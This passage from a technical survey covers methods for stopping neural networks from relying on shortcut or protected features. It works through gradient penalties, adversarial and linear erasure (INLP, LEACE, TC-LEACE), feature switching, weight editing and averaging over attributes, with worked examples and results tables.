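‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₂ ≈ [ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)] / h.

This takes two ordinary passes of backpropagation. For networks with many outputs, *ROAD* (2026), an image-generation paper unrelated to the attribution test of the same name, penalises the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the outputs. The average penalty over random draws equals the penalty on all outputs, and each draw needs only one gradient calculation. The gradients must be squared before averaging, because gradients from different draws can cancel.

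### The loss in "Right for the Right Reasons"

Ross and colleagues train a classifier with the loss

Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here n runs over examples, j over inputs, k over classes and i over the network's weights θᵢ. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if input j should not matter for example n.

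The first term, "right answers", is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct classes high probabilities. The second, "right reasons", grows with the gradient on the marked inputs. The third is weight decay. Unmarked examples add nothing to the second term because their Aₙⱼ are all 0, so people don't have to draw a mask for every example. Unlike methods that alter the irrelevant inputs, this one doesn't require choosing what to replace them with.

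Ross and colleagues penalized gradients on irrelevant inputs, which should always be zero. They decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs because a good model often has small gradients on those inputs when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

They penalise the gradient of the log probabilities because this worked best in practice. One likely reason is that the gradient of the probability is almost zero for confident predictions. With two classes, a score z and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sum of the log probabilities, log p + log(1 − p), has derivative 1 − 2p with respect to z. This is close to 1 or −1 for confident predictions, so the penalty applies to almost the full slope of the score. In the earlier example of a confident classifier with z = 10xₛ at xₛ = 2, the penalised slope is about −10, while the slope of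 the probability is almost zero. But at p = ½ the penalised slope is zero, even if the score depends strongly on the marked input.

### The two-input example with the penalty

Suppose the mask marks the shortcut x₂ in the two-input example, where the correct answer is 2x₁ and x₂ equals x₁ throughout training. Since ∂f/∂x₂ = w₂, training with squared error and no weight decay minimises

m(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ₁w₂²,

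where m is the average of x₁². Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives w₁ + w₂ = 2. The derivative with respect to w₂ then reduces to 2λ₁w₂, so w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 2. Any positive λ₁ therefore selects (2, 0), the only model that fits the training data and also gives the right answer when x₂ changes sign.

Weight decay pulls the solution back towards equal weights. With the extra term λ₂(w₁² + w₂²), the two conditions give

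w₂/w₁ = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂),

so the penalty has to be much stronger than the weight decay. The table shows the solutions for m = 1 and λ₂ = 0.01.

| λ₁ | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output in training | Output in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.990x₁ | 0 |
| 0.01 | (1.32, 0.66) | 1.987x₁ | 0.66x₁ |
| 0.1 | (1.82, 0.17) | 1.982x₁ | 1.65x₁ |
| 1 | (1.96, 0.02) | 1.980x₁ | 1.94x₁ |

The penalty affects only the inputs that the mask marks. If the data contain an unmarked proxy x₃ that always equals x₂, a strong penalty with a small amount of weight decay leads to the weights (1, 0, 1). The output in use is then 0 again, because the model now relies on x₃ instead of x₂ for the shortcut.

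### Choosing the strength of the penalty

People usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set. This fails when the validation set contains the same shortcut as the training set. In the table, the output on data like the training set moves slightly away from the correct 2x₁ as λ₁ grows. People using such a validation set would therefore choose λ₁ = 0, which gives the model that performs worst in use.

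Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are roughly equal in size. A much smaller value lets the network fit the labels through the marked inputs. With a much larger value, the cross-entropy hardly affects training and the network does no better than guessing. In their test, accuracy was highest where the two terms were similar in size at the start of training, and changing λ₁ by a factor of ten in either direction made little difference. They used λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₂ = 0.0001 in most experiments. Choosing λ₁ this way doesn't require data without the shortcut, but the evidence for the rule comes from small networks trained on simple datasets.

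### The original experiments

All the experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units.

Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by adding a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each image. In the training set, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a dark one. In the test set, the shades are random. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test set. The same network trained on ordinary MNIST reached 98% in training and 96% on the test set. With masks marking the squares, the penalty restored test accuracy on Decoy MNIST to the level of ordinary MNIST.

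Each of the 100 examples in Iris-Cancer combines four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, and each diagnosis is always paired with the same iris species. Without the penalty, test accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits of the data, but it fell to 81% when the iris measurements were removed from the test set. With the penalty on those four inputs, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

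The penalty clearly worked in both cases. Deleting the marked inputs would probably have worked too, because the iris measurements are always in the same columns and the corners of MNIST images are almost always blank. Neither dataset tests the reason for giving each example its own mask, which is that an input can be irrelevant in one example and relevant in another.

In principle, a network could satisfy the penalty on Decoy MNIST without giving up the shortcut. The ten training shades are 25 grey levels apart, so the output could stay flat around each shade and change only between them. The masked gradient would then be zero on every training image, but the network could still identify digits by the shades of their squares. The restored test accuracy shows that training didn't produce such a network. Weight decay may have helped prevent it, because a steep change within 25 grey levels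 requires large weights.

The third test measured how many masks the method needs. Ross and colleagues generated images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. A network could learn either rule, but without masks it learned the corner rule from every random start. Masking the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, but this took masks on about 1,000 examples (5% of the dataset). When every training batch included examples with masks, 50 masked examples (0.2%) were enough. Otherwise, with so few masks and a batch size of 256, about half of all batches would contain none, and the penalty would have no effect on those steps. For intermediate numbers of masks and values of λ₁, the network learned a mixture of both rules.

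Masks also changed how much data the network needed. When they covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough for the network to learn the top-row rule. Ross and colleagues suggest that this rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

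Speed was one reason for penalising gradients rather than LIME scores. On Decoy MNIST, LIME took 1.54 seconds per image and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, that is about 26 hours against 3 seconds, and training recomputes the attributions on each pass through the data. The timings are rough, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. The gradient was also more accurate on Iris-Cancer, where LIME found only one important input, which was not an iris measurement.

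### Finding another explanation without masks

Sometimes nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. In each training example, mark every input whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. They often used c = 0.67.
3. Train another model with the penalty on the marked inputs.
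4. Add this model's large-gradient inputs to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

An expert then examines the models and chooses one. On the colour images, the first model learned the corner rule, the second the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition brought accuracy back to its level on ordinary MNIST, but the last model had begun to use some of the grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, later models relied less on the iris measurements and did better on the test set without them. On newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from model to model and test accuracy was unstable.

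The procedure fails when the first model uses the core feature and the shortcut equally. The (1, 1) model has a gradient of 1 on each input, so both end up in the mask. The penalty then works like weight decay and leads back to equal weights. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, his master's thesis, found the same problem in a network with two inputs. He solved it by training two models together, with a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients v and u:

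(v·u)² / (‖v‖²‖u‖²).

This is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. In the two-input example, any two models that fit have weights (1 + a, 1 − a) and (1 + b, 1 − b). Their dot product v·u is 2 + 2ab, which is zero when ab = −1. Many pairs meet this condition, but light weight decay favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, 4 + 2(a² + b²). That pair has a = 1 and b = −1, which gives the models (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each relies on only one input, and someone who knows the intended use can choose between them.

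### Limits and use in 2025 and 2026

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when individual inputs mean little to a person, as with pixels or the numbers that represent a word. They also note that a gradient can be zero far from the decision boundary even when the input matters.

Ross gives some evidence of what a gradient penalty at the training points does not prevent. He penalised the gradient on all inputs, then changed test images slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. The penalised networks resisted changes computed for other networks. When he computed the changes for the penalised network itself, its accuracy fell as the changes grew, and it fell faster than the accuracy of networks trained on such altered images.

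Ghitu and colleagues add that the 2017 loss works well on nonlinear networks only with strong weight decay. Weight decay smooths the network, which helps a gradient that is small at an example stay small near it, but it also hinders learning from the core features. Their loss therefore penalises the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each example. They still treat the 2017 loss as the founding method for training with masks and use Decoy MNIST as a benchmark. Other successors keep the mask but penalise different attributions.

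Penalties on the gradients of all inputs also remain in use. In generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a critic that compares real and generated images, *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* describes a penalty that keeps the length of the critic's gradient close to 1. This limits how steeply the critic's output changes but does not remove its dependence on any feature. In *DREG* (2026), a baseline input-gradient penalty consistently did worse than a penalty on the derivatives of each layer. *DREG* attributes this to single layers, which can amplify or distort signals even when the gradient of the whole network is well behaved. For a target feature, however, the gradient of the whole network matters more, because it describes how the output responds to that feature.

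Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, replace masks drawn by people with automatic ones. They flag an input if its LIME score is high without support from a reference network (a ResNet-50), if its gradient is too large or if its LIME score varies too much between altered copies of the image. Training then penalises the squared gradient on the flagged inputs, blanks those inputs out and adds adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead the network. After each round, the method recomputes the LIME scores and updates the flags. Wang and colleagues report that this combination substantially improves robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. The reference network stands in for human judgement of which inputs are relevant. If it relies on the same shortcut as the network being trained, a high LIME score on that shortcut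 will not lead to a flag.

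## Removing a feature from internal representations, 2015 to 2026

Some penalties act on a network's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers compute, inside an image mask. A mask cannot isolate a property that is spread over the whole input, such as the age, gender or race of a tweet's writer, so several methods remove the property from the activations themselves. These methods need training examples labeled with the property, such as the hospital that took each X-ray, rather than masks.

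The network can be written as f(x) = c(h(x)), where the encoder h turns the input into a vector of activations and c computes the answer from them. If h(x) contains no information about a property, neither does the answer. The answer can also lack that information when h(x) contains it, because c can ignore it. Removing the information about a property from h(x) does not always remove the network's dependence on that property.

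### Gradient reversal

Ganin and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier trained on labelled examples from one source to work on unlabelled examples from another. The property to remove was therefore the source. Their network has an encoder, a task head that predicts the label, and an adversary that predicts the source from the same activations. Training looks for a balance point of

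E = L_task − λL_adv,

where L_task and L_adv are the losses of the task head and the adversary. The encoder and the task head minimise E, while the adversary maximises it by making its own loss small.

Ordinary training software minimises a single loss, so Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. One training step then works as follows:

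1. The encoder computes the activations. The reversal layer passes them to the adversary unchanged.
2. The task head predicts the label and the adversary predicts the property.
3. Backpropagation updates the adversary's weights so that it predicts the property better.
4. The reversal layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. The encoder's update therefore makes the property harder to predict, while the gradient from the task head makes the label easier to predict.

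Suppose raising an activation by a small amount δ would lower the adversary's loss by 0.3δ. Without gradient reversal, training would raise the activation and make the property easier to read. With reversal at λ = 1, training lowers the activation instead, unless the task head's gradient pushes it up more strongly.

Ganin and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on the model's error on data from the new source. The bound grows with how well the best classifier of a given type can tell the two sources apart. Training provides only the current adversary, which may be much worse at telling them apart than the best classifier.

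In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that this difference matters. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The properties to remove were the writer's race (with dialect as a stand-in), gender and age. Each had two equally common values, so guessing would be 50% accurate. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the property from the encoder's activations.

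| Task and property | Property recovered, no adversary | Property recovered, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The adversary scored around 50% in every case. For sentiment and race it scored 49.0%, while the new classifier scored 56.0% with the same architecture and data. On tweets not used to train the encoder, the new classifier scored 59.7%.

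A likely reason is that the adversary trains on the activations of an encoder that is itself being trained to defeat it, whereas the new classifier trains on fixed activations. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had hidden the property only in its training examples, because new classifiers could recover it from those examples too, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%. They also found that the tweets from which the writer's race could be consistently recovered contained rarer words, whose embeddings are updated less often during training.

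Larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once all helped in some settings, but none removed the property completely. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score during training is not reliable evidence and that researchers have to check the result with a separately trained classifier. A recovery rate of 56% shows only that the task head could use race.

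*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2021) uses the same technique to make activations insensitive to adversarial perturbations rather than to a specified feature.

### Linear erasure

Linear erasure has the narrower goal of preventing any linear predictor from recovering the chosen feature. It can edit a trained network's activations without retraining the network.

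Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then projects the activations to remove the direction the classifier used. It repeats these two steps until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round removes more of the activations. A later method, RLACE, instead trains a projection of limited rank against a linear predictor, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes.

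Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact condition that makes the search unnecessary. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when

Cov(h, z) = 0,

meaning that every activation has zero covariance with the property z. For a property with separate categories, this is the same as saying that the average activation vector is equal in all of them. A linear predictor's average output for a category depends only on that category's average vector. If these vectors are equal, the average output is the same for every category, and for a convex loss the predictor can do no better than giving this average every time.

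Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation vector. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ undoes this. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with z. For a property with two values and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

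r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c), where c = Cov(h, z).

### A two-dimensional example

Let the label y and the property z each be 1 or −1, equally often, and let them agree in 80% of examples. The activations are h₁ = y and h₂ = z. Their averages are 0, their variances are 1 and their covariance is 0.6, so c = (0.6, 1). The fraction in the formula then equals h₂, and

r(h) = (h₁, h₂) − h₂(0.6, 1) = (h₁ − 0.6h₂, 0).

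| y | z | Share of examples | Activations before | First activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 10% | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| −1 | 1 | 10% | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

Among examples with z = 1, the average after the edit is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0. It is also 0 for z = −1, so the condition holds. The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for an orthogonal projection that removes the direction c.

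A nonlinear predictor can still recover z perfectly in this example. The four values −1.6, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.6 correspond to z = 1, −1, 1 and −1, respectively, so a rule with three thresholds can identify z.

INLP would damage the representation more in this example. Its first classifier can predict z from h₂ alone, so the first round removes h₂ and leaves only h₁. Since h₁ equals y, and y agrees with z in 80% of examples, a second classifier still predicts z better than chance. The second round therefore removes h₁ as well, which leaves no information for the task.

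### What the guarantee covers in practice

The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image networks for 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. On the fitting data, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On photographs of new people, the average AUCs for the four networks were between 0.538 and 0.554 with a linear classifier and between 0.863 and 0.903 with a small nonlinear network, so most of the information about the attribute remained.

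This matters when editing a deep network because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the feature without destroying useful information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. Earlier attempts to block particular families of nonlinear predictors did not work well against other families.

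LEACE can still change a classifier's behaviour considerably. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, from which a linear classifier predicted the person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the gap between women and men in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 (the root mean square of the gaps within each profession).

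But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158, even though no linear predictor could recover gender from the same data. The guarantee covers averages over everyone, while this gap compares women and men within each profession.

### Amnesic probing

A classifier can recover a property from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether the network uses a property. The method erases the property at one layer, runs the rest of the network and measures how much the predictions change. It applies the replacement test to an internal property instead of an input.

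The measured effect of removing a feature depends on how much other information the edit removes. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and measured how well the network still predicted words. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. A classifier could still recover some part-of-speech information after INLP. The largest effect came at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, whose effect was mild before layer 8. The INLP result was probably due in part to the loss of other information.

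The LEACE paper also introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It fits the edits in order from the first layer, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. In the language model LLaMA-7B, removing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

In the larger Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a model that uses only the frequency of each word or word fragment. Missing grammatical information can't easily explain such a large loss, since word frequencies would still be available. The later layers probably also received activations unlike any in training, as happens when someone covers part of an image with grey. The increase in loss is therefore an uncertain measure of how much the network relies on the removed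 property.

### When the property is correlated with the answer

The most common objection to erasure is that it also removes core information that is correlated with the property. He and colleagues make this precise. Suppose a linear score has average m₁ for examples in one task class and m₀ for the other, and that within each class its average does not vary with z. The averages for the two values of z then differ by

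β(m₁ − m₀), where β = P(y = 1 | z = 1) − P(y = 1 | z = −1).

LEACE forces this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, either the score is uninformative about the task (m₁ = m₀), or its average has to vary with z within at least one task class. The same conflict applies to perfect nonlinear erasure. If the edited activations are independent of z but still informative about a task correlated with z, they must carry information about z once the task label is known.

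In the two-dimensional example, β is 0.6, so the average score h₁ differs by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 between z = −1 and z = 1. LEACE removes this difference by subtracting 0.6h₂ from h₁. A classifier that read only h₁ did not depend on h₂ before the edit. Afterwards its input is h₁ − 0.6h₂, which falls by 1.2 when z changes from −1 to 1 and y stays fixed, so erasing the information about z has made the classifier depend on z.

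The edit also makes the common examples harder to classify. If h₁ contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a classifier that uses the sign of h₁ misclassifies 2.3% of examples before the edit. After the edit, the best single threshold misclassifies 17%, and y and z agree in almost all of those.

He and colleagues found this pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the property was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a pneumothorax, which gives β ≈ 0.77. Earlier work had identified the tube as a shortcut. The table gives AUCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The rows for treated and untreated cases compare pneumothoraces with and without a tube, respectively, to images that show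 neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Untreated cases only | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated cases only | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax, small nonlinear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Without erasure, the linear classifier did better on treated cases, as expected if it used the tube. After LEACE it did much worse on them, so the tube counted against the correct diagnosis. The nonlinear network lost little accuracy, which suggests that LEACE had hidden the diagnosis mainly from linear classifiers.

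One reply to the objection is SPLINCE, an edit that satisfies LEACE's condition but keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label. He and colleagues show that this doesn't resolve the conflict. In the two-dimensional example, SPLINCE keeps the same quantity, h₁ − 0.6h₂, and only rescales it. On the X-rays, retrained linear classifiers performed almost identically after SPLINCE and LEACE, differing by at most 0.009.

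He and colleagues instead propose TC-LEACE, which changes the condition to zero covariance with the property within each task class. In the example, it leaves (h₁, 0.6h₁). A predictor can then still guess z correctly 80% of the time, but only through y, and a classifier trained on these activations can't depend on h₂. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of LEACE's loss in linear accuracy and left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Its condition is better than LEACE's for reducing dependence on a shortcut.

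However, TC-LEACE needs examples of every combination of label and property. Each edit has to find a direction among 768 dimensions, but only about 100 X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax were available to fit it. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly correlated, the improvement over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the property matches the label perfectly, as the shortcut matches the core feature in the earlier two-input example, the property never varies within a class, so TC-LEACE removes nothing, whereas LEACE would remove the label along with the property.

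### Choosing what to switch off

When the labels can't separate the property from the answer, a person may still be able to. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), first splits the activations into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each activation vector as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … ,

where the directions dᵢ are fixed, b is a constant vector and only a few of the strengths aᵢ are above zero for any one input. Each direction is an internal feature. SHIFT estimates how strongly each feature affects the classifier's output, using gradient-based attributions, and a person reads texts in which the most influential features are active. If a feature responds to something irrelevant, such as female pronouns, the person switches it off by setting its strength to zero.

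Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as profession. Switching off the autoencoder features that people judged irrelevant made the classifier rely much less on gender, without any training examples of female professors or male nurses. The method depends on the autoencoder representing gender and profession with separate features. If one feature responds to both, switching it off removes some information about each.

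In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) mask gradients during training so that chosen examples mainly update one part of the network, which they later delete. In one test, they trained a small language model on children's stories, and the chosen examples were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. After the deletion, retraining the model to predict such stories was nearly as hard as teaching a model that had never trained on them. Routing can also affect related material. When they routed only the word "California" to one activation, words such as "Oregon" and "Texas" became associated with that activation too.

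This makes the method less dependent on complete labels, but it is poorly suited to many shortcuts. An X-ray with a hospital tag also shows a lung, so routing the whole image would put what the network learns about both the tag and the lung in the part that is later deleted.

### Editing weights with the help of attributions

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, change a layer's weights instead of its activations. They start from a pair of images, one with the shortcut and one from which someone has removed it. A layer with weights W turns an incoming vector k into Wk. The edit replaces W with

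W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where k* is the incoming vector for the image with the shortcut. The method chooses the vector Λ so that W′k* is close to what the layer produces for the cleaned image. C summarises the incoming vectors from other examples, and the factor C⁻¹ limits the effect on them.

The method uses attributions to choose which layer to edit. It computes Integrated Gradients for each layer, with the shortcut image as the baseline and the cleaned image as the input. By completeness, the scores in every layer add up to the difference between the two predictions, so layers can be compared. The method combines the scores with the direction of the possible edit and selects the layer with the largest result. It repeats this until the difference between the predictions is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

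On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues added a pattern to half the training images of one class. Before editing, the network recognised 100% of that class's test images with the pattern and 94.4% of those without it, a gap of 5.6 points. An edit based on one cleaned image reduced the gap to 1.9 points, and an edit based on 20 reduced it to 0.1. Editing only the last layer with one cleaned image left a gap of 2.2 points, so the choice of layer helped a little. On ImageNet, an edit based on 20 cleaned images reduced the gap from 10.4 points to 2.1.

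The comparison with P-ClArC, an earlier method that projects the shortcut's signal out of the activations, illustrates the objection about correlated information. On CIFAR-10, P-ClArC reduced the accuracy gap to 0.2 points, but the small gap is misleading because accuracy on the affected class fell to about 17% with or without the pattern.

Yang and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The network's accuracy was 61.5% on images without patches and 87.5% on images with them. After an edit based on ten images from which they had removed the patches by hand, accuracy was 61.0% without patches and 62.5% with them. The edit nearly eliminated the benefit the network got from the patches, but did not make it better at recognising the lesions.

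## Architectures that withhold a feature or limit its effect, from 2016

A model's structure can restrict how a feature reaches the output, whatever values the weights take. Penalties and edits instead change a network's weights or activations, and someone has to measure how much dependence remains. The structural guarantees can be exact, but they cover only the input marked for restriction, not its proxies.

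### Averaging over the feature's values

A trained model can predict once for each possible value of the target feature and return a weighted average:

f̄(x) = Σᵥ π(v) f(x with xₛ = v),

where the weights π(v) sum to 1. The actual value of xₛ does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing it cannot change f̄. Dependence on that input is exactly zero, for changes of any size and for any kind of model.

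The average can still be wrong. In the two-input example, the right answer is 2x₁ and the (1, 1) model outputs x₁ + x₂. If x₂ averages 0, then f̄ = x₁. This is better than the original model's output of 0 in use, but it is half the right answer and is now wrong on the training data too. Averaging over x₂ in a model with weights (w₁, w₂) leaves w₁x₁, which discards what the model learned through the shortcut without replacing it. Deleting x₂ and retraining would give 2x₁.

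Deleting a feature can work less well than averaging over it when a proxy is available. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) gives an example in which a fair interest rate is β₀ − x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's salary. The clerks who set the rates in the training data added a term z that depends on race. A third input x₂, such as a postcode, has no effect of its own but has a correlation r with z.

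A model trained on all three inputs learns β₀ − x₁ + z. It gives the postcode, x₂, no weight because race, z, is available during training. A model trained without z learns β₀ − x₁ + rx₂, using the postcode as a proxy for race. Averaging the full model over z, which has mean 0, gives the fair rate, β₀ − x₁. With r = 0.6 and variances of 1, the mean squared error against the fair rates is 1 for the full model, 0.36 for the model trained without z and 0 for the average.

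*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) applies the same average to insurance. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with features x in group d. A model trained without d estimates

Σ_d μ(x, d) P(d | x),

which weights each group by how likely it is given the other features. The discrimination-free price, which Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces P(d | x) with a fixed distribution P*(d), usually the groups' shares of the population. Suppose expected claims are 100 in one group and 200 in the other, the groups are equally large, and occupation has no effect of its own. In an occupation where 90% of people belong to the second group, the model without d charges 190, and in one where 10% do, it charges 110. The fixed weights give 150 for both.

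Grabowicz and colleagues prove that averaging recovers the fair rule, up to a constant, if the target feature only adds a term to the label and if training finds the true function given enough data. The two-input example violates the second condition because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so training cannot separate their effects. The first condition fails when the target feature changes how another input affects the label. For example, if a model adjusts the effect of blood pressure for age, averaging over age removes that adjustment.

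*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) sets the weights π(v) to the feature's overall distribution in the data. Grabowicz and colleagues instead search for the weights that minimise the averaged model's training loss, which is a convex problem for squared error and log loss.

### What remains after averaging

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) averages a classifier's probabilities over the two values of a protected attribute, with equal weight. This takes two predictions per person and no retraining, and it moves each probability by half the difference between the two predictions. The paper tests the method on two datasets: Adult, for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and COMPAS, for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points.

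| Dataset and attribute | Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Logistic regression | 18.7 | 11.6 | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Adult, sex | Random forest | 19.3 | 18.4 | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Adult, sex | Boosted trees | 18.5 | 16.5 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| COMPAS, race | Logistic regression | 23.6 | 16.3 | 66.6% | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, race | Random forest | 18.3 | 13.4 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
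| COMPAS, race | Boosted trees | 18.2 | 14.1 | 66.2% | 65.6% |

None of the averaged models depends on the protected attribute, so the remaining gap comes from other inputs. In the Adult dataset, sex is correlated with education, capital gains and marital status. The random forest's gap hardly changed, which suggests that it had relied on these inputs more than on sex.

Arévalo and Oliva also state a theorem that limits the gap between groups with the same true label to half the average change in the prediction when the attribute flips. This can't be true in general, because a model that ignores the attribute has an average change of zero but can still produce a large gap through a proxy.

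Proxies can also be adjusted if they are known. If the target feature z has influenced an input m, Grabowicz and colleagues estimate the size θ of that influence and replace m with m − θ(z − z*), where z* is the average value of z. This keeps the part of m that z does not explain. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) looks for proxies by measuring how strongly each input is related to group membership, regardless of the prediction task, and adjusts those inputs instead of deleting them.

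Averaging over a feature such as a patient's age is harder for images than for tables, because an image has no separate column for age. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a generative model to produce versions of each medical image with other ages and sexes, and averages a classifier's predictions over them to evaluate the classifier. The guarantee depends on the generator, because if traces of the patient's real age remain in every version, the average still depends on that age.

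### Scaling the feature under a Lipschitz bound

A weaker restriction is to let the feature through at reduced strength. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. With the size of a change measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all inputs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₁.

Suppose the target feature is multiplied by a small number e before it enters such a network. A change of d in the feature becomes a change of e × d at the network's input, so the output changes by at most L × e × d. With L = 2, e = 0.01 and d = 5, this bound is 0.1.

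Without a limit on L, scaling does not guarantee that the network will depend less on the feature, because a weight of 1/e in the first layer restores the feature to full strength. Weight decay penalizes such large weights. In the two-input example with e = 0.1, light weight decay leads to an effective weight of only 0.02 on the shortcut, compared with 1 without scaling. Weight decay encourages this reduction but does not guarantee it, because a better fit could outweigh the penalty on the large weight if the core feature were noisier than the shortcut.

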